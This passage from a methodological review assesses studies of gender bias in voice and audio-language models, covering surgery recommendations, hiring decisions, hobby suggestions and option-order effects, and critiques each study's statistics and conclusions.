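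The masculine preference still affected the results. This model chose the right form for 91 to 94 percent of masculine terms and 77 to 81 percent of feminine ones. The other models, which made less use of the voice, were right for 73 to 77 percent of masculine terms and only 39 to 50 percent of feminine ones. When a model uses the voice poorly, it falls back on its default gender, which in these models mostly harms women.

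Conti and colleagues also found that the more accurate model often took its information about gender from the word "I". When hiding part of the sound reversed the gender, "I" was the most influential word 36 to 46 percent of the time. If audio-language models work similarly, first-person passages may produce a stronger voice effect than impersonal ones. This is untested, since the study covered only older translation models.

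Setting the encoder's output to zero can't replace a transcript in a test of wording cues, because it removes the spoken words along with the voice. The result shows the decoder's general preference. Measuring the effect of a topic still requires a transcript without names.

### Screening the content

Before comparing voice with text, a researcher should remove words that reveal the speaker's gender. These include phrases such as "as a mother" and, in Spanish, adjectives like "cansado" and "cansada" (tired), which change with the speaker's gender. Indirect hints matter too. Ambilduke and colleagues removed the continuation "People might assume I can't handle car troubles on my own" from their dataset. It refers to a stereotype about women without stating that the speaker is a woman.

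Several people should then judge independently whether each text suggests a man, a woman or neither. Liu and colleagues used one volunteer, who agreed with every intended label, but the team had already selected the most stereotyped texts. Neutral texts are harder to judge. Two members of Ambilduke's team reviewed 489 gender items and initially disagreed about 64 of them.

Human judgement isn't enough, because a model may have associations that people don't notice, so the researcher should also give the unnamed transcripts to the model under test and ask whether the speaker is a man or a woman. A neutral text should produce each answer about half the time. With n independent answers, the standard error is about 50/√n percentage points, or 11 points for 20 answers and 5 points for 100. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the researcher has to vary the wording of the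 question or use the probabilities of the two answers.

At least one version of the question should require a choice. Wang and colleagues used transcripts to check that the words in their recordings did not reveal personal information, and they took accuracy well below random guessing as confirmation. But a score that low probably includes many refusals or "unknown" answers, and a model that declines to guess may still have an association that affects its other answers.

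The researcher should also ask the question from the experiment, such as the choice between "lawyer" and "legal assistant". A transcript that produces the same answer nearly every time leaves too little room for a voice or a name to have an effect, even if its words suggest no gender.

The neutral texts that pass these checks can form the main comparison. A smaller set of masculine and feminine texts, each with both voices and both kinds of name, shows whether the result holds for more typical speech. The researcher should report the gender gap separately for each kind of content. If the gap between voices shrinks with gendered texts while the gap between names stays the same, the words are probably overriding the voice more than the name, and a single average would understate the effect of the voice.

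## Does the voice alone change hiring, medical and other decisions?

Decisions about surgery or jobs have direct consequences, unlike choosing "lawyer" or "legal assistant" for a stranger. The promotion test by He and colleagues, in which GPT-4o favoured male voices, was an early attempt to measure such decisions. Later studies cover more models and tasks. They found gender gaps of zero to about 10 percentage points in yes-or-no decisions, and larger differences in some open-ended advice. None of the later studies compares men and women in text as well as in audio, so they can show that a voice changes a decision, but not whether it has a larger effect than a name would.

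### Recommending surgery

Tam and Chen (2025), in *MedVoiceBias*, asked six models whether patients needed surgery. They took 170 cases from DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset, and used voice cloning to produce each one in 36 voice profiles. Twelve profiles came from volunteers, half women and half aged 60 or over. The other 24 came from four speakers who each used six styles, such as happy, sad and whispering. Each model also received the cases as text. The models either answered directly or first reasoned about the likely disease.

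The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model recommended surgery when it answered directly. The last two columns give the gap between men's and women's voices in percentage points.

| Model | Text | Men's voices | Women's voices | Gap, direct answer | Gap, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 26.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
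| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6 | 19.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 97.6 | 76.7 | 73.2 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 11.2 | 14.3 | 15.7 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 53.9 | 93.5 | 83.7 | 9.8 | 2.0 |

In the study, switching from text to audio raised DeSTA2.5's overall rate of recommending surgery by 35 percentage points and cut GPT-4o mini's by 80 percent, from 26.5 to 5.3 percent. Tam and Chen attribute GPT-4o mini's drop to cues in the voice. But that model recommended surgery for less than 4 percent of men, women, young people and old people alike, so the drop had little to do with the speaker's gender or age.

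A change in the written text alone could have a large effect. When Qwen2.5-Omni 3B received automatic transcripts of the recordings instead of the original text, its rate fell from 97.6 to 14.8 percent, although the recordings had an average word error rate of only 6.4 percent.

The overall audio rates also don't fit the rates by gender. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall rate is 31.8 percent, yet its rates for men and women are both below 20 percent. Each of the six overall rates matches a whole number of cases out of 170 (54 out of 170 is 31.8 percent), as it would if the model had answered each case once, so these rates may not include all the voices. It is therefore unclear whether audio raised or lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate.

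The gender gaps are much smaller, and only DeSTA2.5's is clearly more than noise. Tam and Chen's significance test treats every answer as independent, but the answers come from only six to ten voices of each gender (the paper's counts differ). If the surgery rates for voices of the same gender had a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the gap would be 2 to 3 points. DeSTA2.5's gap of 9.8 points would still be significant, but the other five gaps would not. The paper's text gives a slightly smaller gap for DeSTA2.5 of 8 points, with 92.5 percent for men and 84.5 percent for women.

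This gap doesn't necessarily harm women. DeSTA2.5 made the right decision in only 57.8 percent of the written cases, and since it recommends surgery for nearly everyone, it probably recommends many unnecessary operations. Accuracy for each gender would show who was worse off.

When the models reasoned about the disease before answering, DeSTA2.5's gender gap fell to 2 points, and no model had a significant gap. Tam and Chen conclude that reasoning eliminated gender bias. Their data support a large reduction in DeSTA2.5, but the other models had little gender bias to begin with. Five of the six models still treated young and old voices significantly differently after reasoning.

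### Interviews, awards and task assignments

*Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o Audio, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, Qwen2.5-Omni and GLM-4-Voice. For each scenario, GPT-4o wrote 30 short requests in which a speaker described their background and asked, for example, whether they suited a job. Synthetic male and female voices read the same words. The study did not test the same requests as written text.

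For two genders, the researchers' score is the average, over all requests, of

|acceptance rate for men − acceptance rate for women|

| Model | Award | Interview | Task assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.129 | 0.089 | 0.117 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.188 | 0.169 | 0.110 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.147 | 0.205 | 0.164 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 0.213 | 0.186 | 0.185 |

The formula ignores the sign of each difference, so opposite differences add up instead of cancelling out. A score of 0.2 therefore does not necessarily mean a gender gap of 20 percentage points. Suppose that, out of ten jobs, a model accepts only the man for one, only the woman for another, and treats them alike for the other eight. Its score is 0.2, even though it accepts equal numbers of men and women.

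Chance also raises the score. If a model accepted each applicant with a probability of one half and received each request in five male and five female voices, its expected score would be 0.25 even without any bias. Chance has less effect when the model nearly always gives the same answer. Qwen2.5-Omni scored only 0.047 for differences between accents, which suggests that its gender scores are not entirely due to chance. But the accent recordings came from different speech software, so the comparison isn't exact. Shuffling the gender labels among the voices would show what score to expect by chance.

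In another part of the study, the models reversed their decisions more often for young men than for young women. Wu and colleagues chose requests that the models had rejected and had the speaker object over as many as four further turns. GLM-4-Voice reversed its decision for 91 percent of young men and 84 percent of young women, and Qwen2.5-Omni did so for 71 and 69 percent. The paper doesn't give the number of conversations, so the 7-point gap could be chance. The design is still useful because it can detect a model that rejects men and women equally often at first but reverses its decision more often for men.

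The results for course, entertainment and occupation recommendations are harder to interpret. The main score is the highest similarity between any two groups' lists minus the lowest, but men and women form only one pair. The paper doesn't explain what the score compares for gender, and its text swaps the results for GPT-4o Audio and Gemini.

### Hobbies, shopping and stories

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) let 12 models answer freely, because people don't usually give a chatbot a list of options to choose from. It used real recordings of 91 actors, 48 men and 43 women, who each spoke the same 12 neutral sentences with various emotions. The models suggested hobbies for the speaker, wrote a story, profiled the speaker as a customer in a luxury shop, considered them for a television role, and reviewed them as a job candidate. Another language model then extracted details such as the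 hobby or occupation from each answer. A human checker agreed with 97.2 percent of the details in a sample.

The researchers compare the mix of answers for men with the mix for women. With two groups, their distance measure simplifies to

distance = ½ × sum of |percentage for women − percentage for men|

Suppose a model suggests cooking to 40 percent of women and 25 percent of men, hiking to 30 percent of women and 45 percent of men, and reading to 30 percent of both. The differences are 15, 15 and 0 percentage points, so the distance is 15. To match the men's mix, 15 percent of the suggestions to women would have to change.

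| Model | Hobbies | Shopping | Story | Casting | Job candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5 | 45.9 | 28.8 | 19.4 | 22.2 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.6 | 21.7 | 38.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.2 | 14.6 | 7.2 | 11.5 | 1.2 |
| Voxtral Mini | 4.9 | 12.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 6.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average of all 12 models | 14.0 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

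DeSTA2.5 had the largest difference. About 46 percent of its hobby suggestions to women would have to change to match its suggestions to men. It suggested cooking and yoga more often to women, and hiking and martial arts more often to men. The two distributions still overlap by 54 percent, although Lin and colleagues describe distributions this far apart as barely overlapping. These figures exclude answers that appeared fewer than ten times.

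The statistical test is one of the best in this field. The researchers shuffled gender labels among whole speakers, as Shamsaie and Modarressi did, and corrected for the number of tests. All 12 models still showed significant gender differences in the first four tasks, but only five did in the job candidate task.

The small average of 1.9 for job candidates is not good evidence that these models would hire fairly. The models judged actors who spoke a single neutral sentence, and most models described nearly everyone as moderately competent and worth average pay. A model that gives everyone the same assessment can't show a gender gap. With real interview answers, the assessments would vary more, and a gap might appear.

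The prompts may partly explain the larger differences. The casting prompt instructed the model to judge the actor's delivery, and the hobby prompt instructed it to use the implicit context of the recording. The story prompt required the model to state the character's gender. If the model gives the character the speaker's gender, the text model's stereotypes about women and men can influence the occupation it chooses. A text condition with names would help separate this indirect effect from a direct effect of the voice.

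A distance can't be negative, so chance raises this measure too. VIBE also compared speakers with six foreign accents and found average distances between 2.3 and 12.3, similar to those for gender. But only 19 of the 60 accent results were significant, compared with 53 of the 60 gender results. The accent groups had fewer recordings, so more of the distance could be due to chance.

### Gender together with accent

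A model might treat women differently only when they have a particular accent. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) tested this with LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni. They cloned one male and one female voice for each of six English accents and had each voice ask 40 questions, with and without hesitations, on topics such as salary negotiation and renting a home. Gemini 3 Flash rated the 2,880 answers without information about who had asked the question. The researchers did not also give the models the questions as text.

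The woman with an Eastern European accent received the least helpful answers, with an average rating of 3.15 out of 5. Answers to the man with the same accent averaged 0.38 points higher. The next largest gap in favour of men was 0.18 points, for Latin American accents. For American and southern British accents, women received more helpful answers than men. The answers were polite to everyone, but the poorly rated ones usually gave vague advice.

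This pattern is plausible, but one voice for each combination of accent and gender isn't enough to establish it. If individual voices with the same accent and gender shifted the average rating by about 0.2 points, the gap between one man and one woman would have a standard error of 0.28. The Eastern European gap is also the largest of six noisy results, and the largest tends to be an overestimate. Eighteen people confirmed that the answers to Eastern European and Chinese voices were less helpful than those to American voices, but they didn't compare men with women.

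Poor speech recognition could also make LFM2-Audio's answers worse for certain voices, even without any stereotype. The model identified the speaker's gender no better than chance. Its word error rate was 57 percent for Eastern European voices and 15 percent for British ones, though some of these errors occurred because it answered the question instead of transcribing it. Qwen3-Omni identified gender correctly 98 percent of the time, yet it produced only four of the 879 answers with a rating of 1 or 2. The researchers average the gender gaps over the three models, so it isn't clear which model caused them.

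*From Seeing it to Experiencing it* tested the same models and accents with different measures. LFM2-Audio's answers to the Eastern European woman stayed closer to the topic than its answers to the Eastern European man (0.77 against 0.65 on a similarity scale), but were 18 words shorter on average. Its answers to the American woman were 11 words longer than those to the American man. So whether the model served the Eastern European woman worse depends on the measure, which researchers should choose before seeing the results.

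### When both voices get the same answer

Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) found almost no gender gap in accuracy on spoken exam questions in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*. They tested nine models from the Gemini, Gemma, Voxtral and Phi families on 400 multiple-choice questions. A male and a female synthetic voice read the questions in English, Chinese and Korean, with seven accents in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 69.9 percent accuracy with the male voice and 69.7 percent with the female one, across all accents and two orders of the answer options.

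Stereotypes are less likely to influence a model's answer when a question has a right answer than when it asks about a stranger's job, so this null result is weak evidence about hiring. It does suggest that a woman who asks Gemini 2.5 Flash a factual question is about as likely to get the right answer as a man.

Individual answers were less stable than the average. Agreement between the answers to the two voices was moderate to substantial in most cases, at about 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. As with silent audio, changes from right to wrong can cancel out changes from wrong to right. But the study had only one voice of each gender, so switching between two male voices might have changed just as many answers.

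Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step increased this agreement by 19 percent, and making it transcribe the question before answering also increased it. Wei and colleagues describe speech as a "bias amplifier", but they compared text with audio only for language and the order of the options, so their comparison provides no evidence that speech amplifies gender bias.

In Choi and colleagues' tests, the LLaMA-Omni models gave nearly the same answers to men's and women's voices but often preferred the masculine option for both. The 3B model's score was close to zero and not significant, although the paper claims that every model had this preference. The preference also depended on forcing the models to choose, and the table shows what happened when the researchers added the option "Cannot be determined". Positive scores mean a masculine preference, negative scores mean a feminine one,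 and asterisks mark significant results.

| Model | Two options | With "Cannot be determined" | Share choosing neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni 8B | 0.38* | −0.32* | 10% |
| LLaMA-Omni2 0.5B | 0.62* | 0.21* | 11% |
| LLaMA-Omni2 1.5B | 0.24* | 0.24* | 18% |
| LLaMA-Omni2 3B | 0.04 | −0.08 | 16% |
| LLaMA-Omni2 7B | 0.22* | 0.09 | 20% |
| LLaMA-Omni2 14B | 0.17* | 0.03 | 36% |

Only two models kept a significant masculine preference, and one switched to a feminine preference. This casts doubt on Choi and colleagues' suggestion that the speech encoder gives the models a fixed masculine bias. Still, a default can matter even if a model treats men and women alike. If it recommends stereotypically masculine activities to everyone, its advice may suit more men than women.

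Choi and colleagues also asked 300 questions whose answer depends on the speaker, such as "What are my sex chromosomes?" The answers to men and women still overlapped by 0.83 to 0.94, so many of them must have been wrong for one gender. The researchers regard this as a failure to use relevant information from the voice, although a voice is poor evidence about someone's chromosomes and "Cannot be determined" is arguably the best answer. The 14B model chose that answer for 63 percent of these questions when it was an option.

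### The order of the options

A multiple-choice test can produce a gender gap unrelated to the content of the options. In *When Voice Matters*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) gave Qwen2-Audio 732 items from Spoken StereoSet and found that the model tended to avoid the first option regardless of its content, and that this tendency was stronger with female voices.

For example, a model might ignore content and choose the first of two options for 20 percent of men and 10 percent of women. If the feminine option always comes second, the model chooses it for 80 percent of men and 90 percent of women, which looks like stereotyping. Putting the feminine option first reverses the gap, and averaging over all orders, as BASIS-Bench does, removes it.

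Qwen2-Audio's answers differed only slightly between male and female voices, with an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.06 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The published p-values are as low as 0.000014, but together with the effect sizes they imply that the test used about 2,200 answers, or three for each item. The test therefore counted the same recordings several times, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

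Wei and colleagues' figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash show a similar pattern. Reversing the options lowered accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points with the female voice and 1.7 with the male one. This difference could be chance, because the study used only one voice of each gender, but two studies of different models have now found a difference in the same direction. Random ordering alone may not be enough in a small test, since one gender can get more of the unfavourable orders. It is safer to test every item in every order with both male and female voices.

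### Does a benchmark score predict behaviour elsewhere?

*Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?* (Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely, 2025) is the most direct test of this question. The researchers trained Qwen2-Audio, LTU-AS and LLaMA-Omni to choose stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral answers on one benchmark, leaving the speech encoders unchanged, and measured how the models' scores changed on others. One benchmark was Spoken StereoSet, and the other asked whether a speaker was, for instance, the doctor or the nurse.

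Qwen2-Audio learned to choose anti-stereotypical answers almost every time on the benchmark it was trained on. The table shows the percentage of feminine answers (such as "nurse") it gave on the other benchmark, and how the training affected them. The gaps are calculated from these percentages.

| Training and test | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
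|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Spoken StereoSet, tested on occupations | 68.3 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 41.7 | 16.7 |
| Trained on occupations, tested on Spoken StereoSet | 53.3 | 58.0 | 50.4 | 59.3 | 3.0 | −1.3 |

The gender gap shrank on the occupation test, so some of the training carried over. The gap shrank because Qwen2-Audio chose "nurse" and similar answers more often for men. Its answers for women hardly changed, and it didn't choose "doctor" for them more often. You couldn't see this difference from a score that only counts anti-stereotypical answers. The occupation questions include "he" or "she", so the gap of 41.7 points doesn't come from the voice alone.

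The researchers then gave the models four open-ended tasks, in which the speaker asked for help with distress at work, career advice, a promotion or a story. Training the models to avoid stereotypes in multiple-choice questions had small and inconsistent effects on these answers. The models still recommended nursing to some women, while suggesting administrative or leadership roles to men. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores predict longer answers poorly.

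The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Each open-ended task had only ten male and ten female voices. If ratings on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, a comparison of two groups of ten can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 points or more. The experiment also created differences by training a model to pick certain answers, and models don't ordinarily differ in that way. It shows that a model's benchmark score can improve without the model becoming fairer elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether the models with the most bias on one test also have the most on another.

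Results from separate studies suggest that they sometimes do. Five models, or close relatives of them, appear in both BASIS-Bench and VIBE:

| Model | BASIS-Bench, gap with recordings | VIBE, average distance over five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5 | 3.8 | 24.7 |
| Step-Audio 2 | 2.7 | 9.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Voxtral | −0.1 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −0.3 | 2.7 |

The order is the same, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, and Voxtral and Qwen2.5-Omni are practically tied in BASIS-Bench. But DeSTA2.5 also had the largest gender gap in Tam and Chen's surgery test, so it seems to respond to gender across quite different tasks.

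The size of the bias is much harder to predict than the order. Voxtral had almost no gap in BASIS-Bench or the main experiment, yet about 12 percent of its shopping profiles in VIBE would have to change for women's to match men's. A near-zero benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a model will have little bias in a different use. Someone who plans to use a model for job interviews should test it on interview answers, with the same prompt and type of output as the real system.

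### Results for current voice models

Most public results on decisions and advice are for GPT-4o Audio, Gemini 2.5 and open models from 2024 to 2026. Qwen3-Omni is one of the better-studied newer open models, with results for professions, adjectives, continuations and helpfulness. Al Ali and colleagues tested Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni on professions and adjectives.

Shamsaie and Modarressi tested two newer commercial models, gpt-realtime-2 and gemini-3.1-flash-live, and reported results by speaker gender. The tests measured how well the models recognise a speaking style, so they don't show whether the models would give men and women different advice. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2 in May as the company's first voice model with reasoning comparable to GPT-5. GPT-Live-1 became the default voice model for paying users in July, and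 a smaller version became the default for everyone else, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). None of the decision studies discussed here tested either GPT-Live model.

The published results of developers' own pre-release tests may be too general to answer questions about gender. OpenAI's comparison of voices for GPT-4o also covered four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Accuracy was slightly but not significantly lower with the 27 varied voices than with the preset ones. The varied voices included men and women, but the report gives no separate results by gender and covers no hiring or medical decisions, so a model could pass this test and still recommend promotion more often for men.

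Results for an older model also don't reliably predict results for its successor. In VIBE, the average distance between men's and women's answers was 17.0 for Qwen2-Audio and 2.7 for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, a later model from the same developer.
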